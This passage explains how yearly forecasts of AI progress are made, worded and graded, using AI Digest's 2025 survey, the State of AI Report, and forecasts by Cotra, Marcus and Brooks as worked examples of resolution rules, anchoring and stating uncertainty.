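# Yearly forecasts of AI progress: how they are made, scored and checked against what happened

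## What yearly AI forecasts are and who publishes them

A yearly AI forecast is a public prediction about what will happen in artificial intelligence over roughly the next twelve months. The usual subjects are AI systems' scores on standard tests, AI companies' revenue, government action on AI and public opinion. Researchers, investors, critics of the industry and amateurs publish these forecasts, mostly between October and January, and some check their own predictions a year later. The investor Nathan Benaich and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each began a series in 2018 that is still running.

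### One forecast from start to finish

AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, opened an online survey on 30 November 2024 about what AI would do in 2025. One item was "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" Forecasters call this a forecast question, meaning a question about the future with a deadline and a stated way to determine the answer.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems get a score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe it as hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, with less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. A computer can check the answers, and the score is the percentage of problems solved. (Adam Binksmith directs AI Digest. Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a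 forecasting group that helped to create the survey.)

The organisers gave entrants the state of the art, the best score any AI system had reached on a benchmark by a given date. It was 2% when the survey opened. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a much higher score, which the organisers listed as 24% and described as their best guess. They kept the survey open until 20 January 2025, so some people forecast from a starting score of 2% and others from 24%.

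According to Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath and later analysed the survey, 353 people answered this question. Each gave the score they thought AI was as likely to beat as to miss, and 132 also gave a usable range around it. The median forecast was 40%.

After the deadline, the organisers resolved the question, meaning they officially decided the answer. They followed resolution criteria, which are written rules fixed in advance that cover details such as which AI systems count. The answer was 40.7%, a figure from Epoch AI's own tests. The organisers then scored each entrant with a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number, and used the scores to rank entrants on a public leaderboard.

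The median forecast of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7%, but the match overstates the forecasters' foresight because the median combines forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. People who answered before it had a median below 24%, a score AI had already passed when 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high, according to Epoch AI, and the combined median fell between the two groups. Epoch AI has since audited the benchmark and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which raised scores, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores on the corrected version are not directly comparable with the 2025 figure.

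### Four kinds of exercise

AI Digest's survey is one of several formats, which differ mainly in who forecasts, whether they give probabilities, and who judges the outcome.

| Kind of exercise | Who forecasts | Form of the forecast | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open survey | Anyone who fills in the form | Numbers and probabilities | The organisers |
| Yearly list | A named author or team | Plain statements, confidence labels, dates or probabilities | Usually the author |
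| Collection of public predictions | Public figures and commentators | Whatever words the speaker used | The collector |
| Expert panel or forecasting platform | Selected experts, or any registered user | Numbers and probabilities, often revised | The institute or platform |

**Open surveys.** AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* covered five benchmarks, including FrontierMath. It also had four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are, one on public concern about technology, and one on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Every question was optional. Answers stayed private by default, and high scorers appeared on the leaderboard under a random identifier unless they chose to show their names.

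Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the latest annualized figure can be much higher than the revenue it took in over the year. Binksmith and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion the following August.

The survey drew 421 entrants, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Of the entrants, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The crowd median therefore reflects the views of a self-selected group,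 many of them worried about AI, rather than those of AI researchers at large.

Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. Since he had also entered, he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, as he notes in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That post announced a second survey, on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and the "uplift" that AI gives its users. Entries closed on 25 January 2026, and the forecasts are still unresolved in early December.

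**Yearly lists.** Benaich, who has invested in AI companies since 2013, publishes the annual State of AI Report, a review of research, industry and politics that closes with about ten predictions, given without probabilities. The October 2026 edition has nine, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. The next edition grades each prediction as a hit, a miss or a partial, so the forecast year runs from autumn to autumn.

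Outsiders sometimes supply the missing probabilities. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a commentator estimated how likely the 2025 predictions were and opened markets on them at Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. He agreed to accept the report's own grades as final.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), made 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*, grouped under the headings high, medium and low confidence. He contrasted them with Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. His list for 2026, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, was shorter and didn't use the headings. In both posts he also graded his earlier predictions.

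Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who writes at Planned Obsolescence, relies much more on numbers. For measurable quantities, she gives a median and 20th and 80th percentiles. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 is $110 billion, and her 20th and 80th percentiles are $60 billion and $300 billion. For things that are harder to measure, she estimates how likely AI is to be able to do specific tasks. She thought it about 80% likely that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for some 20 guests by the end of 2026, and about 20% likely that it could manage a typical wedding with 100. She checked ten such forecasts as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), delegating much of the work to two AI models but making the final judgments herself.

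Brooks reviews his forecasts every year, although they are not one-year forecasts in the strict sense. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. Each prediction is marked "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) colours the dates as they pass to show whether each prediction was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. By August 2026 he had judged every prediction dated before 2030, a few of them before their dates had passed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired the long tables but kept the yearly review, along with five broader predictions about the decade to January 2036.

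**Collections of other people's predictions.** In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor continues what she calls a yearly tradition of evaluating predictions from past years and collecting new ones. She gathers statements that company heads, researchers and pseudonymous posters on social media have already made, rather than asking anyone to forecast. Only a few of these people stated a probability, and hardly any said how to tell whether they had been right, so Taylor often has to decide what a prediction meant before she can mark it true or false.

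She calls her selection a convenience sample and names its main bias, which is that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI soon. Her lists are still useful because they include the heads of the leading AI companies, who reach a large audience with their forecasts and have little reason to fill in a survey.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose forecasters it chooses. They get a new set of questions every month, and the programme is planned to run through 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also lists 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists also explain their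 reasoning, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds.

Many LEAP questions have horizons longer than a year, but the institute often pairs a long horizon with a short one. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success and how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes questions about a single programming benchmark for both 2026 and 2030.

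Metaculus is a forecasting platform where any registered user can make forecasts all year round. Users revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the platform combines them into a running estimate. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had 13 questions linked to AI Digest's survey, some with as few as eight forecasters at one point. Manifold had its own version of the FrontierMath question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, and its rules named AI Digest as the source for the answer. Such parallel versions collect forecasts from different people but use the same judgement of what happened.

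### Why the forecasts run for one year

The most obvious reason for a one-year deadline is that people can check the result while the forecast still matters. Taylor prefers near-term predictions because she can evaluate them sooner. By contrast, the last of Brooks's 2018 predictions won't fall due until he is in his nineties.

AI can also change a great deal in a year. Looking back on the 2025 survey, Epoch AI pointed out that the prominent models GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not existed a year earlier. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% in thirteen months. Someone forecasting a few weeks ahead could usually do well by adding a little to the current score, but a yearly forecast requires a view on how fast AI is improving.

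The pace of AI progress also causes problems for organisers, because the baseline can change while people are still answering. This happened to AI Digest when OpenAI announced o3, and to the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026, when the evaluation group METR added a new model to its benchmark 18 days after the institute launched a survey about that benchmark.

### What the organisers hope to learn

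Accountability is the most common reason given. Brooks (2021) complains that anyone can make predictions and that usually nobody holds them accountable, and he presents his yearly review as a way to hold himself accountable for his own. Benaich's team makes the same complaint about its own field in the State of AI Report: "Most year-ahead commentary in AI is never checked." The Forecasting Research Institute lists accountability first among LEAP's principles and wants to find out whose predictions prove most accurate. It also hopes the forecasts will help decision-makers plan.

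Some forecasters also publish to make an argument. Brooks wrote his original list to slow down what he saw as irrational exuberance about robots and spaceflight. People who take AI catastrophe seriously are often told that they must expect it within months, so Cotra wanted it on record that she thought 2026 would most likely pass without anything too crazy happening, though she still gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI.

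In late 2024, people disagreed about whether AI progress was about to stall. AI Digest's organisers responded by asking people to "pre-register" their expectations, or write them down before the evidence came in, so that nobody could quietly adjust them afterwards. Cotra's experience suggests why this helps. She suspected that in earlier years she had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated AI's practical usefulness, but she could not really tell because she had not registered clear predictions.

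The most ambitious aim of yearly forecasts is to test beliefs about the longer future. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress from 2025 through 2027, and included many figures they could check along the way. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses the comparison with what happened as an additional way to forecast when the larger changes will come. AI Digest similarly asked entrants by what year they expected human-level machines, so that it could see whether those who expected them soon forecast 2025 better than those who did not.

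It is unclear how much one year's results can show about the odds of extreme outcomes. Cotra does not think she should mechanically revise her odds on such outcomes based on how her smaller predictions turn out. She chose the smaller tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Epoch AI raises the more basic difficulty that someone can expect human-level AI to be decades away and still expect benchmark scores to climb fast, because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades off. Two people who disagree in this way could forecast the same FrontierMath score, and the result would then give no reason to prefer either person's view of the following decades.

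## Choosing and wording the questions

A question must state in advance what would count as the answer, or forecasts on it can't be graded fairly. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for contest questions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a small example. It replaces "Will Congress do a good job?" with "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?", which is better because it has a quantity, a threshold and a deadline. The best version also names a particular newspaper's approval tracker as the source for the answer and specifies which update to use.

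Questions about AI usually also need to specify which systems qualify, how many attempts they get and how much they may spend. All eleven questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey had a deadline of 31 December 2025. Forecasters answered some with a number, so those questions had no threshold. The table gives the starting figures, mostly as Epoch AI lists them.

| Subject | What entrants forecast | Starting figure |
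|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | Best average score | 0.61 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Best percentage solved | 55%, then 71.7% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Best percentage solved | 35% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | Best percentage solved | 24.5% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Best percentage solved | 2%, then 24% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Chance of Medium or higher | Low |
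| OpenAI's model autonomy rating | Chance of Medium or higher | Low |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Chance of High or higher | Medium |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating | Chance of High or higher | Medium |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Combined annualized revenue | $4.7 billion |
| Public concern | Share of Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.5% or less |

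### What the rules have to settle

METR built RE-Bench to measure how far AI can automate AI research. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, each measured in its own unit. METR therefore converts the results to a common scale, on which the starter code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, and averages the seven scores. An AI system that improves on the reference solution scores above 1. The median human in METR's tests, a skilled engineer with eight hours per task, scored 0.66.

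The survey's rules, as reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, also bar an AI system from spending more on computing than a human would be paid for equally good work. The best result at the end of 2024 came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 128 half-hour attempts at each task and kept the best one. Binksmith and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300, compared with $1,500 for the median human result, so the result qualified. Without the limit, a company could raise its score by paying for more attempts, and the answer to the question would depend partly on its budget.

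Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that the exact budget seldom matters for her own forecasts, because AI usually either fails at a task on any realistic budget or does it far more cheaply than a person. The budget did matter for FrontierMath. The organisers were unsure whether o3's reported result fell within the cost limit, so they interpolated their 24% from estimates of what o3 and human mathematicians would cost.

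The number of attempts can change a score even more. Suppose a system solves a certain problem 30% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰). AI Digest set the limit for each benchmark by asking what humans doing the same work could do:

- On RE-Bench, AI systems could make repeated attempts and keep the best, because the human engineers could also see their scores as they worked.
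- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, they got one attempt. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gives the reason, which is that working programmers generally can't see the tests that will grade their fix.
- On Cybench, they got up to ten. Teams in hacking contests can usually submit several answers, but often with waiting times or penalties. The organisers call ten a "judgement call" in the rules copied in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*.

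These rules excluded some well-known results. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI lists this score as the starting figure after the announcement. Binksmith and colleagues later said they did not count the score because it was the best of five attempts. Late entrants may have started from a score that the question's rules excluded.

Question writers also have to state which version of a benchmark counts. The Cybench rules specified the 40 tasks published in August 2024. A version of OSWorld is harder to specify because its maintainers update it continuously. Epoch AI notes that an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and that about 10% of them depend on live web pages. A rise in the best score could therefore come from better AI, easier tasks or both.

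OpenAI's own ratings decided the four risk questions. One was whether OpenAI would report a system with a "pre-mitigation" score of Medium or higher on cybersecurity, meaning its rating before the company added safeguards. The organisers could read the published rating instead of judging for themselves how dangerous a model was. But OpenAI also controlled the scale, and in April 2025 it replaced the whole framework and stopped rating persuasion, which left the persuasion question without an answer. The wording also meant that entrants were partly forecasting OpenAI's willingness to publish a high rating, and some expected it to hold back.

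The public-concern question relied on Gallup, which regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The wording "by December 31st 2025" could mean the last poll of the year or the highest one. The rules in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* settle this by averaging the latest four months of results for "advancement of computers/technology". Under the same rules, if Gallup added a separate AI category, the organisers would add the two shares if no respondent could be in both, and otherwise take the larger one.

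Averaging helps because the numbers are small and coarse. In a table that Gallup (2026) released in May, the technology row shows 1% in two of seven columns and an asterisk, meaning less than 0.5%, in the other five. People can name more than one problem, so the columns total 133% to 143%. The category is also an imperfect measure of concern about AI, since Gallup might count someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment. Cotra calls the measure awkward and would rather track how highly people rank AI among political issues, but she knows of no regular poll that asks this.

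### Loose wording

The yearly predictions in the State of AI Report require much more judgment from the grader. One prediction in the 2025 edition was that AI agents would "make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". Several groups reported discoveries over the following year, and the graders scored the prediction as partial because there was no broad agreement that the discoveries were significant. The prediction did not specify who would decide what was meaningful. A more precise version might have named a journal or a panel of scientists.

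Another prediction was that opposition to data centres "takes the US by storm and sways certain midterm/gubernatorial elections in 2026". "By storm" is vague, and the deadline was too late, because the report comes out in October and the elections were in November. The graders could not know the results when they graded the prediction, again as a partial. To show that the issue swayed an election, they would also need some idea of how people would have voted otherwise. The same list included a prediction that a major AI lab would return to open models "to win over the current US administration", so the grader has to establish a motive as well as an event.

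Some predictions in the series are specific. One from 2021 was that the market value of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, would reach $500 billion. Another from that year was that JAX, a programming framework, would grow from 1% to 5% of the new code projects created each month, as measured by a named website. Both were clearly wrong. By contrast, the full text of one prediction for 2027 is "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and researchers disagree about what would qualify.

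### Compound questions

Some predictions combine several conditions that must all come true. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a major retailer would report that purchases by AI agents made up more than 5% of its online sales "as AI agent advertising spend hits $5B". The graders found that neither condition had been established and recorded a miss.

The chance that both of two things happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given that the first has happened:

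P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer condition had a 30% chance and the advertising condition a 40% chance. If they were independent, so that meeting one didn't change the chance of the other, the chance of both would be 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. But both depend on whether shoppers let AI agents buy things for them. If a retailer did pass 5%, the chance of $5 billion in advertising might rise from 40% to 80%, and the chance of both would then be 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. It could never exceed 30%, the chance of the less likely condition. If meeting one condition made the other less likely, the chance of both would fall below 12%, possibly to zero.

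A forecaster who multiplies the two numbers would therefore give half the right probability in this example. One who imagines a boom in AI shopping and judges how plausible it sounds could easily guess too high, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. Even four independent conditions that are each 80% likely have only a 41% chance of all coming true. Organisers can avoid much of this problem by asking about each condition separately, which also gives a clear result when only one is met.

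Joining conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. OpenAI's High rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk applied if a model helped an expert develop a new kind of threat *or* gave meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. If these conditions had chances of 10% and 30% and were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be 37%. Epoch AI found that many entrants argued against the first condition being met, correctly in its view, but underestimated the second. A State of AI prediction about Chinese labs used the phrase "on a major leaderboard", which also works like an "or" because a lead on any one of several leaderboards could satisfy it.

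The answer to even a simple benchmark question depends on whether someone runs the test and publishes the score. Some entrants expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance. The final RE-Bench figure came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them.

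### Background figures and anchoring

Most people answering a survey have not followed every benchmark, so the organisers supply recent figures. These help, but they also act as anchors, meaning that people start from them and often adjust too little. A wrong figure biases the forecasts of everyone who uses it in the same direction, so taking the median does not remove the error.

This happened with Cybench. Entrants saw a best score of 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already recorded 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organisers did not know this while the survey was running. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the score entrants saw. Adding 27 points to the correct score would have given 72%. Entrants may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation illustrates how much a ten-point error could matter.

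The revenue baseline was also too low. The $4.7 billion combined OpenAI's annualized revenue for August 2024 ($3.6 billion), a projection of $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. Many entrants said they expected revenue to double or triple, so a low baseline would have lowered their forecasts. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure supplied, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. This would still have been too low, so the baseline explains only part of the error.

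Cotra's answer shows how strongly a baseline can influence a forecast. She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, and at first she blamed this for her low forecast of about $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the supplied baseline by a growth rate, which made her answer an annualized figure like the baseline. Epoch AI looked for the same confusion in the 33 written explanations for this question. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two to full-year revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell.

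The FrontierMath question used a starting score of 24% for o3, based on OpenAI's internal results, but the final answer came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3's best score was about 18.7%. Anyone who added expected progress to 24% therefore started about five points too high.

The answer options can act as anchors too. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) has a scale from $5 billion to $40 billion, which may reflect what its creators thought plausible. Forecasters could still put probability beyond either end, and they gave 12.9% to a total above $40 billion. Manifold had to revise its FrontierMath ranges after AI did better than expected, and *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* groups all scores below 35% into one option.

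### Score ceilings

RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum, but code can be improved only up to a limit. The survey's background material gave an estimated ceiling for each of the seven tasks, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 with an average of 1.82. Some entrants forecast more than this, and Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they had not considered the ceiling.

Epoch AI slightly overstates the case in calling 1.82 a theoretical maximum. The estimates were for what a human could reach with a week per task, and the same material gave a rough guess of around 2.0 with no time limit. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore very unlikely to be right, but not impossible. The figures were also in the "more info" part of the survey, where a hurried entrant could easily miss them.

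The practical ceiling on SWE-bench Verified is below 100% because some of the problems are faulty. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% contain errors, and in its own tests models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The faults matter most as scores approach the ceiling, when even a forecaster who expects AI to become extremely good at programming has to estimate how many problems are faulty. One trader on Manifold thought the best score would probably pass 90% if about 3% of the problems were faulty, but not if 7% were.

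### What is easy to resolve and what matters

Five of the eleven questions in the 2025 survey were about benchmarks, because a benchmark provides a number, a history of earlier scores and a public record of the result. The organisers cared about benchmarks mainly as evidence about other things, such as whether AI could soon do AI research by itself. But a high score on RE-Bench doesn't show that AI can do the whole job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

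The more important quantities are harder to measure. One is uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who use it. METR ran an experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August but considers the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the measured benefit too small.

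A precise threshold doesn't solve the problem if nobody can carry out the test. Cotra gave a 10% chance to AI research being almost fully automated by the end of 2026. By her definition, the leading AI company could then fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The definition is useful for thinking about what automation would mean, but no company is going to run that test. Some of her other forecasts rely on judgement. She predicted that AI would not be able to write a paper that "could get published" in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. When she checked this forecast in the summer, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

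Revenue lies between these extremes. It is a number, and it reflects what customers pay. The organisers left out Google, Microsoft and other large companies because nobody could cleanly separate their AI revenue from the rest. The same problem arose when xAI bought the social network X during the year, so the organisers had to plan to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately. Companies also count revenue differently. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, when customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it. A question about "publicly reported" revenue therefore adds up figures that do not measure quite the same thing.

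### The questions for 2026

The only reason AI Futures Project gives for the choice of subjects in the second AI Digest survey is that it considers these developments the most important to track. The problems of 2025, however, suggest reasons for several of the changes.

Under "Software Engineering", the 2025 survey asked about SWE-bench Verified. The best score reached 80.9% by the end of the year, leaving perhaps ten points of room for improvement. The 2026 question under that heading uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* asks how many months the time horizon takes to double. The calculation uses every model that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against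 their release dates, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope.

One trader defended the fitted line, arguing that individual measurements are noisy and a single lucky result at the end of the year should not settle the question. But the fitted line makes the question harder to understand. Another trader expected a horizon of 19 to 24 hours by December and could not work out which answer this implied. Growth from the January record of 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours is almost two doublings in a year, or roughly one every six months, but the fitted figure also depends on when the records in between came, and can even depend on models from the previous year. A third trader calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the answer would have been 3.7 months.

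The survey also added a question on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as AI masters the old ones, so the index does not have the fixed ceiling of a single test. But its units are abstract, and its meaning could change. The rules in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* therefore use the official scores at the end of the year and let the organisers adjust the scores or drop the question from scoring if the old and new versions of the index are not comparable. The time horizon question has a similar clause in case METR replaces its tasks. Cotra expected METR to need new tasks to accurately measure a time horizon of even 24 hours.

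A new question on public opinion asks about AI directly, taking the share of Americans who tell the polling company YouGov that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and subtracting the share who say the reverse. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* lists two acceptable wordings for the poll and is annulled if YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of the year. The choice of poll matters a great deal. A trader gave the latest YouGov result in January as minus 11 points, while Cotra cited another pollster, David Shor, who had found optimists ahead of pessimists by 4.4 points.

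For the time horizon and the index, the new rules also specify how to apply the human cost limit when an AI system solves only some of the tasks. For example, suppose ten tasks would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 for humans to do, and an AI system solves six of them. The organisers add up the costs of the six cheapest tasks, which total $210. For each of the four unsolved tasks, they add $60, the highest cost among those six, to allow for money spent on failed attempts. The system's total budget is therefore $450.

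The rules for all three questions give Lifland the final decision. For the time horizon and the index, he may also include a model released in 2026 that testers evaluate only after the year ends, if the delay gave it no unfair advantage. In 2025, a missing evaluation could stop a strong model from counting toward the answer, as may have happened on RE-Bench. The new clause reduces that risk, but entrants now have to allow for how he might use his discretion.

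## How forecasters state their uncertainty

Two people might predict that a company's revenue will reach $100 billion, one nearly certain and the other guessing. If revenue reaches only $60 billion, the confident forecaster made the worse mistake, but a grader can tell this only if both stated how sure they were. Yearly forecasts come in six main forms, and the form limits what a grader can calculate afterwards.

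| Form of answer | Example | What a grader can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | State of AI Report | Share of predictions that came true |
| Confidence words | Marcus | Share that came true under each heading |
| Single probability | Ajeya Cotra on tasks AI will manage | A score for each forecast, and calibration if there are enough of them |
| Median with an 80% interval | AI Digest's 2025 survey | Size and direction of the error, and how often intervals contained the answer |
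| Three percentiles | Cotra on revenue | The same, plus an approximate probability for any other value |
| Full probability curve | Manifold markets with several ranges | A score based on the probability given to the actual answer |

### From bare predictions to full curves

One of the State of AI Report's open predictions is that an AI agent will work for customers for a month and then fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with the underlying model unchanged. The prediction has no probability attached, so next year's graders can only record a hit, a miss or a partial. Without probabilities, graders also can't correct for forecasters who raise their hit rate by predicting things that are nearly certain.

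Marcus put 17 of his 25 predictions for 2025 under high confidence, six under medium and two under low. A grader can check whether the high-confidence predictions came true most often, but not whether "high" meant 75% or 99%. Two low-confidence predictions are also too few for a useful comparison. Marcus also hedged the wording of some predictions. For example, he wrote that "we may well see" a large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part, a statement that is not strictly false if no attack happens.

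Economists have also surveyed people about their expectations in words, but two people who both answer "likely" may mean quite different things. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) criticises such questions and traces how economists came to ask for probabilities instead, since an answer of 70% means the same from anyone who understands the scale.

A single probability suits a yes-or-no question. Cotra listed five tasks, gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each by the end of 2026, and said she expected to get four of the five right. If 80% was the correct probability for each task and the tasks were independent, she would have a 33% chance of getting all five right and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. Five predictions therefore give little evidence of whether her 80% is well calibrated.

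Very small probabilities are even harder to check. She forecast a 5% chance that an AI system would outdo the world's leading expert in every field, and a 2.5% chance that AI systems could sustain themselves if all humans died. If neither happens, the result will be consistent with her forecasts, but also with forecasts of 0.01%.

Forecasters usually state a quantity as a median with an interval around it. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, meaning the forecaster thinks the true value has a 10% chance of falling below the interval and a 10% chance of falling above it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of this kind from economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The economists' typical forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 2.5% a year, with a 10th percentile of 1% and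 a 90th of 4%.

The same data show why the spread between forecasters is a poor substitute for individual intervals. Half of the economists gave a median between 2% and 3%, but individually they were much less sure than this agreement suggests. AI Digest's headline result has no interval. AI Futures Project describes it as the median of the forecasters' medians.

A full probability curve, or a set of probabilities for ranges that cover every possible answer, gives a grader the most information. Manifold's market on the 2026 YouGov poll has eight ranges for the share of Americans who see more benefits in AI minus the share who see more drawbacks. At one point traders gave 12% to a difference below minus 30 points, 23% to minus 30 to minus 20, 26% to minus 20 to minus 10, and 25% to minus 10 to zero. Together these give about an 85% chance that the second group is larger. The median is roughly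 minus 14 points, assuming the probability is spread evenly within each range.

### Fitting a curve to three percentiles

Most people won't draw a whole probability curve, but a grader can approximate one from a few percentiles. Cotra's forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 has a 20th percentile of $60 billion, a median of $110 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. The range from $60 billion to $300 billion is a 60% interval, so she expects the actual figure to fall outside about two in five such ranges. A grader who mistook it for an 80% interval would judge her too harshly.

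To find the probability she would give to, say, revenue above $200 billion, a grader has to choose a curve that passes through her three points. A bell curve on an ordinary scale works badly because, when it is centred on $110 billion and as wide as her range, it gives a 22% chance that revenue will be negative.

A logarithmic scale avoids this. Equal distances on it stand for equal multiples, so the step from $50 billion to $100 billion is as long as the step from $100 billion to $200 billion, and no point is below zero. It also fits the way people think about growth, which is in multiples. The three companies' annualized revenue was $30.5 billion in December 2025, so Cotra's percentiles have it growing to about 2, 3.6 or 9.8 times that amount.

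Her forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, shows the same pattern more clearly. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, her median 24, and her 80th probably around 40, though she doubted METR could measure that accurately. The gaps are 9 and 16 hours, but the ratios are almost equal at 1.6 and 1.7. An ordinary scale is better for quantities that grow by addition. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, and she forecast a rise of 15. Net public favourability toward AI also needs an ordinary scale, because it can be negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

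Her revenue forecast is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, because $110 billion is 1.8 times $60 billion, while $300 billion is 2.7 times $110 billion. A symmetrical bell centred on her median would put the outer percentiles at about $49 billion and $246 billion instead. One simple solution is to use a narrower half-bell below the median and a wider one above it:

1. Take natural logarithms of the three figures (in billions), which gives 4.09, 4.70 and 5.70.
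2. Measure the distance from the median to each side, which is 0.61 below and 1.00 above.
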